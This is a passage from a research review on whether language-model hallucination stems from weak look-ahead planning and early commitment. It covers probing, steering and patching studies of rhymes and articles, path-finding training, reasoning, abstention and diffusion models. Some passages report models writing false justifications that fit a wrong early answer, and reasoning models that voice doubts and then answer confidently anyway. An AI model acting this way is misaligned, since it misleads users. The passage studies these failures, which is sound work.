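A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may represent "Austin" before it writes "is". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin", the representation affects which city the model names. It probably doesn't affect the choice of "is", which would follow whatever the capital was. The hallucination argument depends on backward planning, in which a planned word influences the words before it. If a model would write the same opening with or without a city in its hidden states, representing the city early doesn't stop it from starting a sentence it can't finish correctly.

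Many earlier studies counted a model as planning if a probe could predict a later word from its hidden state. Hanna and Ameisen object that a probe could also predict many tokens ahead in a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which takes no planning. To test this, they gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. For Llama 3 8B, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 (1 is perfect).

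They then replaced the hidden states at that position, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The models switched to the other animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the animal did not change. The models still had access to the rest of the original prompt, so they may have derived the animal from it. Either way, the information the probe picked up had little effect on the models' output.

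In ordinary prose, even probes find little about words further ahead. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes on three models' continuations of general text. The probes' accuracy fell steadily for tokens further ahead, and at eight tokens ahead they did no better than guessing from how common each token is. Probes this simple could miss a plan stored in a more complicated form.

### "An" before "accountant"

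English articles provide a small test of backward planning. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model must choose "an" before it writes the noun. Hanna and Ameisen gave 458 descriptions of this kind to Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All the models usually wrote "a" where it was correct. The 0.6B and 1.7B models never wrote "an", the 4B and 8B models sometimes did, and the 14B model did in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

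A small model might fail because it doesn't know the word "accountant". To rule this out, the researchers used simple subtraction. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model should write "is 1". If more than one dog remains, it should write "are". The researchers also supplied the verb, sometimes the correct one and sometimes the wrong one, and checked which number the model wrote next. These tests included a 32B model.

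| Qwen-3 model | Writes "is" when one animal is left | Right number after the right verb | Right number after the wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Fails | Always | Nearly always |
| 4B | Slightly less than half the time | Always | Nearly always |
| 8B | Always | Always | Nearly always |
| 14B and 32B | Always | Always | Much less often |

The small models could do the subtraction but did not use the result when choosing the verb, so they wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog". (The paper's main text describes this as a failure of models below 14B, but in its appendix the 8B model always chooses the right verb.)

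The last column is the most relevant to hallucination. When a small model failed to plan, its sentence was ungrammatical but had the right number. When the researchers forced the two largest models to continue from a wrong "is", the models tended to write "1" even though more animals were left, which made the sentence grammatical but false. So in this test the false statements came from the models that were better at making a sentence agree with its opening. These models choose the right verb when it isn't forced, so they would rarely make this error on their own here. But the error resembles snowballing, where GPT-4 wrote false factors to match a wrong "No".

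A wrong article does less harm, because a different noun may also make the sentence true. For example, a model can complete "Someone who handles financial records is a" with "bookkeeper". When the researchers supplied the wrong article, even the best models wrote the intended noun only 30% to 40% of the time.

Hanna and Ameisen studied how the models choose between "a" and "an" by breaking the models' internal computations into features, much as Lindsey and colleagues had done with Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the 14B model, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, and they activated other features that promote "an". Switching off the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely where it was correct, and multiplying their activity by five made "an" much more likely where the model had failed to write it. Neither change had much effect on the article when the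 noun took "a". The models seem to write "a" by default and need the plan only when the noun takes "an".

The model might have learned "an accountant" as a single phrase, which would require no planning. Hanna and Ameisen found a similar mechanism for "is 1 dog left", where they think this explanation is much less plausible. When they amplified the noun features while holding all the other features fixed, the effect mostly disappeared. The noun features therefore act mostly through intermediate features, such as those that promote "an", rather than by raising the probability of "an" directly.

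The ability does not extend to every language. In a Spanish version, the models had to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun. No model wrote "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it, and the researchers found few planning features.

### Changing the planned word

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found signs of planning in much smaller models. They tested 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on questions and rhymes. They used steering, which requires no feature dictionary, and moved a model from one answer to another with this vector:

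steering vector = 1.5 × (average hidden state for the new answer − average hidden state for the old answer)

For the question task, they wrote questions that suggest one of two nouns, such as "heart" and "eye". They computed the averages at the question mark and added the vector at that one token. Steering changed both the noun the models gave and the article before it, so a model steered from "eye" to "heart" wrote "an" less often and "a" more often. This happened in all 23 models.

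Hanna and Ameisen asked whether a model chooses the right article for each noun, while Maar and colleagues asked whether steering shifts the share of each article in the expected direction. A model can show such a shift and still often choose the wrong article, so Maar and colleagues' result does not necessarily conflict with Hanna and Ameisen's finding that small Qwen-3 models never write "an". Hanna and Ameisen also found weak versions of the mechanism in their 4B and 8B models.

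The steering results have another possible explanation. Questions about eyes and questions about hearts differ in topic as well as in their answers, so a vector computed from them may change which topic the model represents, much as editing the question would. The model would then choose the article and noun for the new question. It would still have to take account of the noun when it writes the article, but the results wouldn't show that it had stored the answer at the question mark.

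To study rhymes, Maar and colleagues steered models at the end of the first line of a couplet. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words that rhyme with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed without steering. Only the models that were worst at rhyming did substantially worse.

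The changed words in the middle of the line suggest backward planning, but the changes might not have made the new rhyme any easier to reach. To test this, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second line, then had each model supply a last word again. If the model had chosen the earlier words to fit a rhyme, those words alone should make that rhyme more likely. All the models produced a word with the line's original rhyme more often than chance. They reproduced the new rhyme from steered lines about as often as they reproduced the rhyme of unsteered lines.

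### Do models plan their rhymes?

The best-known example of latent planning comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, in which someone saw a carrot and had to grab it. Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line, which ended with "a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "a powerful habit", so the words leading up to the rhyme changed too.

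They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. When they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time.

A smaller model produced the same rhyme with no sign of planning. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which continued "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They looked for a feature that pointed to a later word. Suppressing the feature early also had to change the next token, change at least one word in between and remove the later word. No feature met all these conditions. Features for "habit" affected the output only just before the model wrote the word. At that point, the model seems to have combined a cue from the sounds in "grab it" with one from the compulsion in "had to".

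The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for the later "1" was already active when the model was writing a comma early in the line. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. On other tasks, and sometimes at neighbouring tokens in the same program, the model improvised. So a single poem is not enough to classify a model as a planner or an improviser.

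Hanna and Ameisen found mixed evidence of planning when they had the Qwen-3 models complete 985 couplets. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time. When the researchers suppressed its features for the original rhyme and amplified those for another, it ended the line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. They then tested whether the earlier words of the steered line prepared for the new rhyme. They removed the last word from both the steered line and the original, and had the model complete each with steering still on. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, which suggests that the steered line's earlier words did not make the new rhyme more likely.

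In most of these couplets, the model seems to begin the second line with little planning and look back for the rhyme sound near the end of the line. The larger models sometimes planned a short phrase ahead. For example, a feature for "night" could be active before the model wrote "in the night".

Ma and Rui studied where models keep information about the coming rhyme, using 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the rhyme from the hidden state at the line break. They also used activation patching to replace hidden states with those from a couplet that called for a different rhyme. Patching every layer at the line break redirected the rhyme 67% of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but at most 7% of the time in the other 13 models. In Llama-3.1-70B, patching at the last word of the first line redirected the rhyme 75% of the time, compared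 with 2% at the line break.

Most of the models therefore kept attending to the rhyme word while they wrote the second line. In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads copied the rhyme information to the line break and accounted for about 90% of the effect there. The study used only five pairs of prompts, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is too wide to be explained by the small sample. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break worked well in Gemma-3-27B and in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test.

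| Models | Does something represent the rhyme before the line begins? | Do earlier words in the line prepare for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes, often the exact word | Yes |
| Gemma-2-2B (one couplet) | No sign of it | No |
| 23 models with 1B to 32B parameters | Yes, the rhyme sound | Yes, more than chance |
| Qwen-3, up to 14B | Yes in the 8B and 14B models, the rhyme sound | Little, mostly within short phrases |
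| 14 models with 0.6B to 70B parameters | At the line break, only Gemma-3-27B uses it | Not tested |

Some of these disagreements come from the methods. The studies by Lindsey, Nainani and Hanna can detect a plan only if their feature dictionaries contain it. Steering and patching at the last word of the first line can't distinguish a plan from a memory of that word, because replacing the hidden state for "fright" with the one for "fear" is close to changing the prompt. A model that attends to "fright" could still choose each word to set up the rhyme, so Ma and Rui have not shown that the other models improvise.

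The remaining evidence suggests that models commonly prepare for a word a few tokens ahead but much more rarely prepare a whole line. Planning a few tokens ahead would often be enough to avoid a bad factual opening, because an opening like "Marden studied painting in" is only a few tokens long.

### A poor plan at the start

Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, propose that models do plan, but badly at first. They write the probability of a whole response s, given a prompt I, as

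P(s | I) ∝ P(I | s) × P(s)

The prior, P(s), reflects what responses in this domain usually look like, and P(I | s) measures how well a response fits the prompt. People's prompts differ from a model's own way of writing, so the model is uncertain which responses fit and relies more on the prior. As it adds its own text, it becomes less uncertain, and its plan follows the prompt more closely. If this applied to factual questions, a model might begin with a typical answer and correct it only after writing the wrong opening.

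They tested this on number sequences with two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In one experiment, the models saw 64 numbers drawn at random around some average and had to continue the list. Each model then started again from 64 numbers that it had generated itself. These were the averages of the first new number in four of the seven conditions:

| True average | Llama, after the random numbers | Llama, after its own numbers | Qwen, after the random numbers | Qwen, after its own numbers |
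|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43.7 | 49.2 | 49.2 | 50.5 |
| 10 | −1.9 | 9.4 | 8.5 | 10.2 |
| 0 | −9.6 | −2.7 | −4.4 | −3.2 |
| −30 | −31.8 | −34.3 | −29.5 | −29.1 |

Llama's first number was often too low, and later numbers moved towards the true average, as the theory predicts. The evidence that a model's own text reduces the bias is weaker. For Llama, the two starting points gave significantly different results in five of the seven conditions. Llama was closer to the true average with its own numbers in three of these and further away in two. For Qwen, none of the seven differences was significant.

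In the other experiment, the models listed guesses at people's heights. As the list grew, a probe on the hidden states predicted the number eight tokens ahead more accurately, and almost perfectly for Qwen. Yan and colleagues interpret this as a plan becoming firmer. But they used greedy decoding, which often falls into repetition, and a probe can predict a repeating list even if the model isn't planning, just as it can with 0, 2, 4, 6.

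None of these numbers is a fact about the world, and Yan and colleagues leave open whether free text follows the same pattern. The biographies that Zhao and colleagues studied show no sign of the pattern, but the best-known facts probably came first, which could hide a tendency to do worse at the start.

### When training fails to teach look-ahead

The experiments so far examine models after training. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that next-token training can itself prevent a model from learning to look ahead. They built a path-finding task in which several arms branch out from a central point, and the model has to write the path from the centre to the end of one arm. It receives all the connections in random order, for example 2→9, 4→7, 4→2 and 7→1. If the start is 4 and the goal is 9, the right answer is 4, 2, 9.

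The only real choice is the step after 4. It is easiest to make by working backwards from the goal, since only one connection leads to 9 and only one leads to 2. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) points out that predicting this one token requires the model to trace the whole arm.

In training, the model is given the true tokens "4, 2" when it predicts the 9, so it only has to find a connection that starts with 2. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the model has learned the shortcut, it can predict every later token easily, and it can learn to work backwards only from the first choice.

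That choice gives little guidance. If the model has to combine l operations, each from a set of size |C|, there are |C|ˡ possible combinations. Five operations with ten candidates for each make 100,000 combinations, and a combination with one wrong operation gives no better results than one with all five wrong.

As predicted, the models did no better than chance, finding the right path about 1/d of the time when there were d arms. This held for two transformers, one of them already trained on ordinary text, and for Mamba, which has a different architecture. The test graphs had the same shape as the training graphs, and the models had fitted up to 200,000 training examples perfectly. When Bachmann and Nagarajan forced a random first step, the models almost always followed that arm outwards, whether or not it led to the goal. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear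 why* (2025) reports the same failure on graphs of several sizes.

This failure closely resembles the planning account of hallucination. The model makes an unsupported first choice, continues with steps that each look correct, and ends up in the wrong place. Here, however, the prompt contains all the information the model needs, whereas a model that invents a painter's city may never have stored the right one.

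Models learned the task when trained to write the path in reverse, starting from the goal, because then no step required looking ahead. On some of the easier graphs, they also learned it when blanks replaced the true earlier tokens during training, which removed the shortcut.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, changed only what the model has to predict in training and kept the order in which it writes tokens. On graphs with two arms, a model trained to predict only the next token stayed at 50% accuracy regardless of the amount of training data. A model trained to predict the token after next as well reached 100% with half a million examples. It still wrote one token at a time when tested, so the first model's failure came from the training objective rather than from autoregressive generation.

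A simplified version of the model shows how this works. Predicting a token further ahead trains the first layer to attend to the goal, and the second layer can then find the point before it. In a second task, the path branched at every step, so the model could not use the Clever Hans cheat. Ordinary training now gave better results with more data, but predicting extra tokens still worked better in most settings. On a logic task called 3-SAT, accuracy rose from 10.4% with ordinary training to 87.5% when the model had to predict seven tokens at once. On Countdown, a number puzzle, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

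Predicting several tokens does not always solve the path task. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that this method failed on graphs with five longer arms, but that a model trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens had perfect accuracy.

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, disputes the wider conclusion. With small changes to the task, a model can learn it through ordinary next-token training. One change is to list each arm's connections in order from the centre outwards, while still mixing the arms together. This leaves the Clever Hans cheat in place, so the cheat can't be the whole cause of the failure. Another change is to hide or replace some of the earlier tokens during training. The model then has to trace two or three connections at once, and these smaller problems prepare it for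 the full one. Frydenlund argues that the original task is hard because it is too minimal to offer any smaller problems to learn from.

The fixes worked less well on larger graphs, so they don't show that ordinary training can teach long searches. But they weaken the conjecture that the same failure affects tasks such as story-writing, where an author may need to know the resolution before introducing the conflict. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test this conjecture. The results on articles and rhymes are also evidence against a general failure, since language models learned at least some look-ahead from ordinary text.

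Hanna and Ameisen think a weaker version of the argument may still apply. When a model fails to predict "an" in training, the training text supplies the word anyway, so this kind of training does little to encourage planning. Reinforcement learning on the model's own text might encourage it more, because a badly chosen opening would then lower the model's score.

### Does planning prevent false answers?

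None of these studies measured hallucination. The subtraction test comes closest, because the number in the sentence can be false, but false numbers appeared only after researchers supplied the wrong verb. The other experiments graded articles, rhymes, programs, random numbers and paths.

Planning can also lead a model to a false answer. A model may represent the wrong city before it writes "Marden studied painting in", and those words will then fit that city. Maar and colleagues cite work in which models that researchers had biased towards a wrong answer often wrote explanations leading up to it. They treat this as planning because the answer shaped the text before it.

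To test whether limited planning causes hallucination, a study would need factual questions that a model answers in full sentences. Researchers could check whether the model's hidden states represent an answer before it writes the opening words, then insert or remove that representation. If limited planning does cause hallucination, removing the representation should make a model that plans well switch to an opening such as "I don't know where", while a model that plans poorly should keep the same opening and complete the sentence with a false answer.

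If limited planning causes hallucinations, larger models should write fewer openings that they can't finish truthfully, because both forms of planning improve with size. Larger models also store more facts, so a fair test would use questions whose answers none of the models has stored. The existing figures don't show a simple trend with size, since the very small MiniCPM5-1B rarely gave false answers on Artificial Analysis' benchmark. But a model can learn to begin with "I don't know" without being able to plan a sentence.

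If a model doesn't look ahead, it should give more false answers when the city is the last word of a sentence than when it is the first, because the words before it make it harder to abstain. If the problem is too little computation before the answer, putting the city last should reduce false answers, since each earlier word adds computation. A lack of sentence planning can't explain the many errors that Yeom and colleagues found at the first token of a short reply, before the model had written an opening.

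## What happens when a model can think first or write out of order

If a model hallucinates because it starts its answer too soon, it should hallucinate less when it can delay or revise that answer. Developers can have a model reason in writing before it answers, build one that writes in any order, or let it replace tokens it has already written. These changes don't add facts to the model, so they should help least when the model never learned the answer.

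### Answering before or after the reasoning

The order in which a model writes its reasoning and answer has the clearest effect on tasks where the prompt contains everything the model needs. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) hid numbers in a passage of about 1,000 tokens, in sentences such as "The secret key X is 42". The model had to find the numbers and put them into a formula, such as (X + Y) × Z. They asked the model to give either its reasoning or its answer first. Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary autoregressive model, was right 91.8% of the time when it reasoned first and 29.4% when it answered first.

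The model wrote both an answer and its reasoning in each case, so the difference can't come from length, which is the only source LeCun's formula allows. Early commitment predicts a large difference, because a model that answers first has to find three numbers, add two of them and multiply by the third before writing any intermediate result.

A model cannot, however, work out the birthplace of Ilse Marden, the invented painter, from her name, so reasoning can help only if it makes a stored fact easier to recall or makes the model more likely to abstain.

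### Thinking before recalling a fact

Reasoning helps models recall facts. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off. They used 1,000 questions from each of two factual datasets, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions, and sampled up to 100 answers per question. Most questions asked for a single fact. All three models found the right answer to more questions with reasoning on, and the gap often grew with the number of samples. Reasoning therefore produced some answers that the models almost never gave without it. Reasoning helped no more on questions labelled as complex than on simple ones.

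To test whether the content of the reasoning mattered, researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length.

| Before the answer, Gemini 2.5 Flash writes or receives | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think.", repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Its own reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Its own reasoning, if every fact in it is correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

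(Figures are the share of single answers that were right. The last two rows come from a separate simulation, so comparisons with the first two are approximate.)

The repeated sentence contains no information about the question, so its benefit is good evidence that some wrong answers come from too little computation. Part of the gain might come from being in reasoning mode, which the model's training may favour. But writing the sentence once helped less than repeating it, so the extra computation also matters. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit increased with the amount of filler up to about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

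The filler had a modest effect. After subtracting new mistakes, it fixed about 7% of the failures on SimpleQA-Verified and 18% of those on EntityQuestions. Even with its own reasoning, the model failed on 72% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions.

The content of the reasoning helps too. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model wrote while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest back to the model with reasoning switched off. The model did better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. For example, it could not name the tenth king of Nepal until it had a list of the first nine.

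Reasoning also helps most where direct recall is weakest. Calderon and colleagues found that it raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 percentage points for the least visited Wikipedia pages and 11.3 points for the most visited. For GPT-5, it raised recall by 19 points on questions that reversed the article's order and 12 points on questions that followed it. With reasoning on, the models gave the same right answer more consistently, so the gain didn't come from more varied guesses.

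A model can also write false facts while it reasons. On EntityQuestions, Gekhman and colleagues found that 71.1% of answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, but only 32.2% were right when at least one was false. Hard questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers. The gap was much smaller between answers to the same question. A line fitted to the success rates with and without false facts had a slope of 0.86, where 1 would mean no difference. Random noise in the success rates would also lower the slope, so this is weak evidence that the false facts caused the wrong answers.

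### Answers that are fixed early in the reasoning

A model that reasons before answering may still commit early if its hidden states already favour one answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for early commitment in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They interrupted the reasoning at various points and made the model choose one of four options immediately. They also trained a probe to predict the model's final choice from its hidden states, and had another language model judge whether the text so far indicated an answer.

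On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers matched the final choice with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning. The answer became clear from the text only much later. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, accuracy started much lower. For DeepSeek-R1, predictions from the probe and from the text then improved at about the same rate. Stopping the reasoning as soon as the probe was confident reduced the number of tokens by up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

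So most of the reasoning on the recall questions made little difference to the answer. These questions were multiple-choice and displayed the right answer, and Calderon and colleagues had found that models can often recognise answers that they fail to produce. This may explain why the result differs from the gains in *Thinking to Recall*. The probe predicts the model's final choice whether or not it is correct, so accurate early predictions don't mean that the model committed too soon.

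### More reasoning can mean less abstention

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench* that reasoning makes models abstain less. If models guessed because they hadn't had time to notice that they lack an answer, reasoning should have made them abstain more. The benchmark has over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight.

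The researchers compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the instruction-tuned models they were built from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They were worse at abstaining even on mathematics problems, the kind of task reasoning training is meant to improve. When the researchers deleted information needed to solve a problem, the models often made it up.

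Increasing the tokens s1.1 had for reasoning from 512 to 4,096 made it more accurate on answerable questions. For unanswerable questions, abstention did not improve on one mathematics set and fell on another. The DeepSeek model showed the same trend, while results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

Early commitment doesn't explain these failures well, because the models often wrote about their doubts while reasoning and then left them out of the answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, a 2025 paper, likewise reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

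Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training rewards definite answers. They tested versions of Tülu 3 released from successive stages of its training. Abstention mostly improved in the earlier stages but fell after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A system prompt that described when to abstain raised abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models, which suggests that they could have abstained more without extra computation.

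These results come from only two pairs of old models, graded by an automatic judge that matched human labels 88% of the time. Newer models may behave differently. Changes other than more reasoning can also reduce factual errors, since GPT-6 Astra improved most at the settings that allow very little reasoning.

### Models that fill in text in any order

A diffusion language model starts with a row of masked positions, or blanks. On each pass, it predicts a token for every blank, and the program keeps those with the highest confidence scores. The last word of a sentence may appear before the first, and each prediction can draw on text to its left and right. If writing from left to right were a main cause of hallucination, these models should hallucinate less.

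*Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) compared two diffusion base models with similar autoregressive base models on three tasks from the HalluLens benchmark: 5,000 short factual questions, 250 requests for long answers, and 2,000 questions about invented names of species and medicines.

| | Llama-3-8B | LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream-7B (diffusion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions: hallucination rate | 85.94% | 95.13% | 89.06% | 92.54% |
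| Short questions: abstained | 28.72% | 21.40% | 18.12% | 26.96% |
| Short questions: correct | 10.30% | 3.92% | 9.06% | 6.04% |
| Long answers: claims with support | 40.8% | 27.1% | 37.6% | 34.5% |
| Invented names accepted as real | 73.35% | 87.10% | 94.05% | 98.50% |

(The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model attempted.)

The diffusion models did worse on all three tasks. LLaDA and Llama are similar in size and architecture, but their developers trained them separately, so LLaDA may have stored fewer facts. Dream and Qwen are easier to compare because Dream's developers started from Qwen's weights, although Dream could have lost some of what Qwen had learned during the further training.

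For that pair, the result on short questions depends on whether you count false answers as a share of the questions each model answered or of all the questions. Dream was wrong more often when it answered, but it also abstained more, so it gave a false answer to about 67% of all the questions, compared with about 73% for Qwen. Dream also gave fewer right answers, so its lower overall rate of false answers is little evidence that diffusion is better.

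Guo and Tan then varied the number of passes from 128 to 1,024 for the long answers. LLaDA's score, which combines accuracy and coverage, stayed at about 0.27. Dream's score improved with every increase but reached only 0.340 with 1,024 passes, compared with 0.387 for Qwen. Guo and Tan describe Dream's improvement as refinement, but neither model can change a position once it has filled it. The extra passes probably help Dream because it makes fewer guesses at once. With 128 passes, it has to fill about eight of the 1,024 positions at a time, and with 1,024 passes it fills one.

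Diffusion also produced new kinds of failure. In a sample of 200 bad outputs, human annotators found:

- Incomplete denoising, with repeated fragments or empty symbols where words should be: 60% of LLaDA's outputs and 44% of Dream's.
- Context intrusion, a sudden jump to an unrelated topic: 38% and 58%. One answer about the mushroom *Suillus salmonicolor* went on to explain how to find the area of a triangle.
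- Premature termination, where the text stops abruptly: 18% and 13%.

Some outputs had more than one problem. People don't usually call such broken text hallucination, so its presence makes the comparison less informative about fluent falsehoods. Guo and Tan also point out that training had not prepared the models to fill in 1,024 positions at once.

Results for instruction-tuned models were mixed. LLaDA2.0-mini, a diffusion model built from the autoregressive Ling-mini-2.0, accepted 39.25% of the invented names as real, while Ling accepted 80.20%. On short factual questions, their hallucination rates were almost the same, at 89.89% and 90.58%. Of LLaDA2.0-mini's 1,215 refusals, 564 contained the stock phrase "As of now, there is no". It may have learned a habit of refusing rather than a better way to detect gaps in its knowledge.

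### Diffusion models also commit early

Standard diffusion models can't change a token once they have filled it in, which makes these comparisons a less fair test of early commitment. Guo and Tan argue that snowballing therefore takes a new form, in which an early mistake can distort the text on both sides of it.

The early token can even be the answer. In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) recorded the order in which LLaDA-8B filled 512 positions on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. In 73.9% of its responses, the model filled in the final answer before at least half of the reasoning that appears above it. *Rethinking Reasoning with MDLMs* (2025) also describes diffusion models that fill in a wrong answer and then a justification for it, much as GPT-4 did with the false factors of 9677.

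To test whether the early answer itself is harmful, Yeom and colleagues turned GSM8K school math problems into multiple-choice questions, with one position reserved for the answer's letter. Without intervention, the models filled this position almost immediately. In one condition, the researchers kept it blank until halfway through generation. In another, they delayed a reasoning token that the models would otherwise have filled at about the same time as the answer.

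| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

Delaying the answer eliminated about a quarter of the errors in the LLaDA models and a third in Dream. This is some of the most direct evidence that committing early causes mistakes, and it comes from models that don't have to write from left to right. But the experiment covered only mathematics, and the reserved position made the models answer unusually early.

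Answering after reasoning can improve accuracy much more in short responses than in long ones. On MATH-500, Yeom and colleagues allowed LLaDA-8B to fill only positions near the leftmost blank, so that the answer came after the reasoning. This raised accuracy by 9.3 percentage points when the response had 256 positions, but by only 0.4 points when it had 1,024. In the short responses, a model that fixed its answer early wasted most of the space on reasoning that came too late to affect the answer.

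LLaDA can also delay a difficult answer without any intervention. When Yu and colleagues asked for the answer first, it filled in the result of X + Y + Z after about 10 of its 256 passes, but left the result of (X − Y × Z) × W until about pass 203. It still solved only one of the 109 problems with the harder formula, so waiting doesn't help if the model can't do the calculation.

### False objects in descriptions of images

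Results are mixed for diffusion models that describe images. In *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026) had six such models describe 500 photographs and measured the percentage of mentioned objects that weren't in the picture. Dream-VL had the lowest rate, at 11.7%, slightly below the best autoregressive model, InternVL2.5, at 12.6%. The other five diffusion models had rates between 15.1% and 19.8%. One of these, Dimple, shares its training data with the autoregressive LLaVA-Next but had a rate of 19.6%, compared with 14.5% for LLaVA-Next.

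The two models that the researchers examined more closely tended to fill in false objects 22 to 26 passes later than real ones, out of 128 passes, and with less confidence. In one caption, a model wrote "clock" and "vase" in the last three passes, and neither was in the room. You'd expect the reverse if false objects came from answering too soon. By the late passes, the model had filled in the words it was more confident about, but it still had to fill the remaining blanks.

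A separate test shows that a model can settle on an answer long before writing it. Atabuzzaman and Thomas gave LaViDa-LLaDA multiple-choice questions about bird species in which the right option was short and the wrong ones were long. It answered only 6.4% correctly, mostly because it tended to pick long options. It usually filled in its answer letter on the last of eight passes, but its prediction on the first pass matched that letter in 97.3% of cases. The model wrote no reasoning in between, so it had nothing new to base its choice on by the last pass.

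### Replacing tokens after writing them

Reasoning models already revise their work in a limited way, by writing "wait" and trying again, but this doesn't necessarily make them abstain more often. Kirichenko and colleagues report that s1.1 abstained less than the model it came from, even though s1's training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise its own reasoning at length.

Token editing goes further and overwrites the mistake. In *LLaDA2.1*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe a diffusion model that can do this. On each pass, the model finds the most probable token v for every position and its probability p(v). Two thresholds then determine what happens:

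- If the position is blank and p(v) > τ_mask, the model writes v.
- If the position contains a different token and p(v) > τ_edit, the model replaces that token with v.

To teach the model to edit, the researchers replaced some tokens in the training text with random ones and trained it to restore the originals. The model can also return to an earlier block of text after writing a later one.

The nearest thing to a measurement of factual errors is the score on TriviaQA, the trivia dataset:

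| Size | LLaDA2.0 (no editing) | LLaDA2.1 (with editing) | Ling 2.0 (autoregressive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | 66.88 | 72.93 | 69.76 |
| Mini | 51.33 | 54.24 | 55.63 |

(LLaDA2.1 scores are for its more careful setting.)

The improvement may not come from editing, because LLaDA2.1 also had additional training, including reinforcement learning. Scores also did not rise on every knowledge test. The smaller model's score on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, fell from 81.80 to 78.59. A fairer test of editing would compare LLaDA2.1's answers to the same factual questions with editing on and off.

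Editing will also probably have only a small effect on hallucination, because the model replaces a token only when it gives a different one a high probability. This could correct a slip that later text makes obvious. But in the Ilse Marden example, no city has a probability above 0.40, so with an editing threshold of 0.5 the model would keep Vienna even if she came from Graz. It would also keep a false answer to which it gave a probability of 90%, like some of those that Simhi and colleagues found.

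### The same model in two orders

Comparisons between diffusion and autoregressive models always involve some difference in training. Researchers can avoid this difference by comparing a diffusion model with itself when it is made to write from left to right.

| Model and task | Measure | Its usual order | Left to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B, hidden numbers, reasoning first | Right answers | 69.0% | 64.0% |
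| LLaDA-8B, hidden numbers, answer first | Right answers | 57.3% | 47.2% |
| LLaDA-8B, GSM8K, step by step | Right answers | 74.3% | 83.2% |
| Dimple, image descriptions | False objects | 19.6% | 16.2% |
| LaViDa-LLaDA, image descriptions | False objects | 18.4% | 17.5% |

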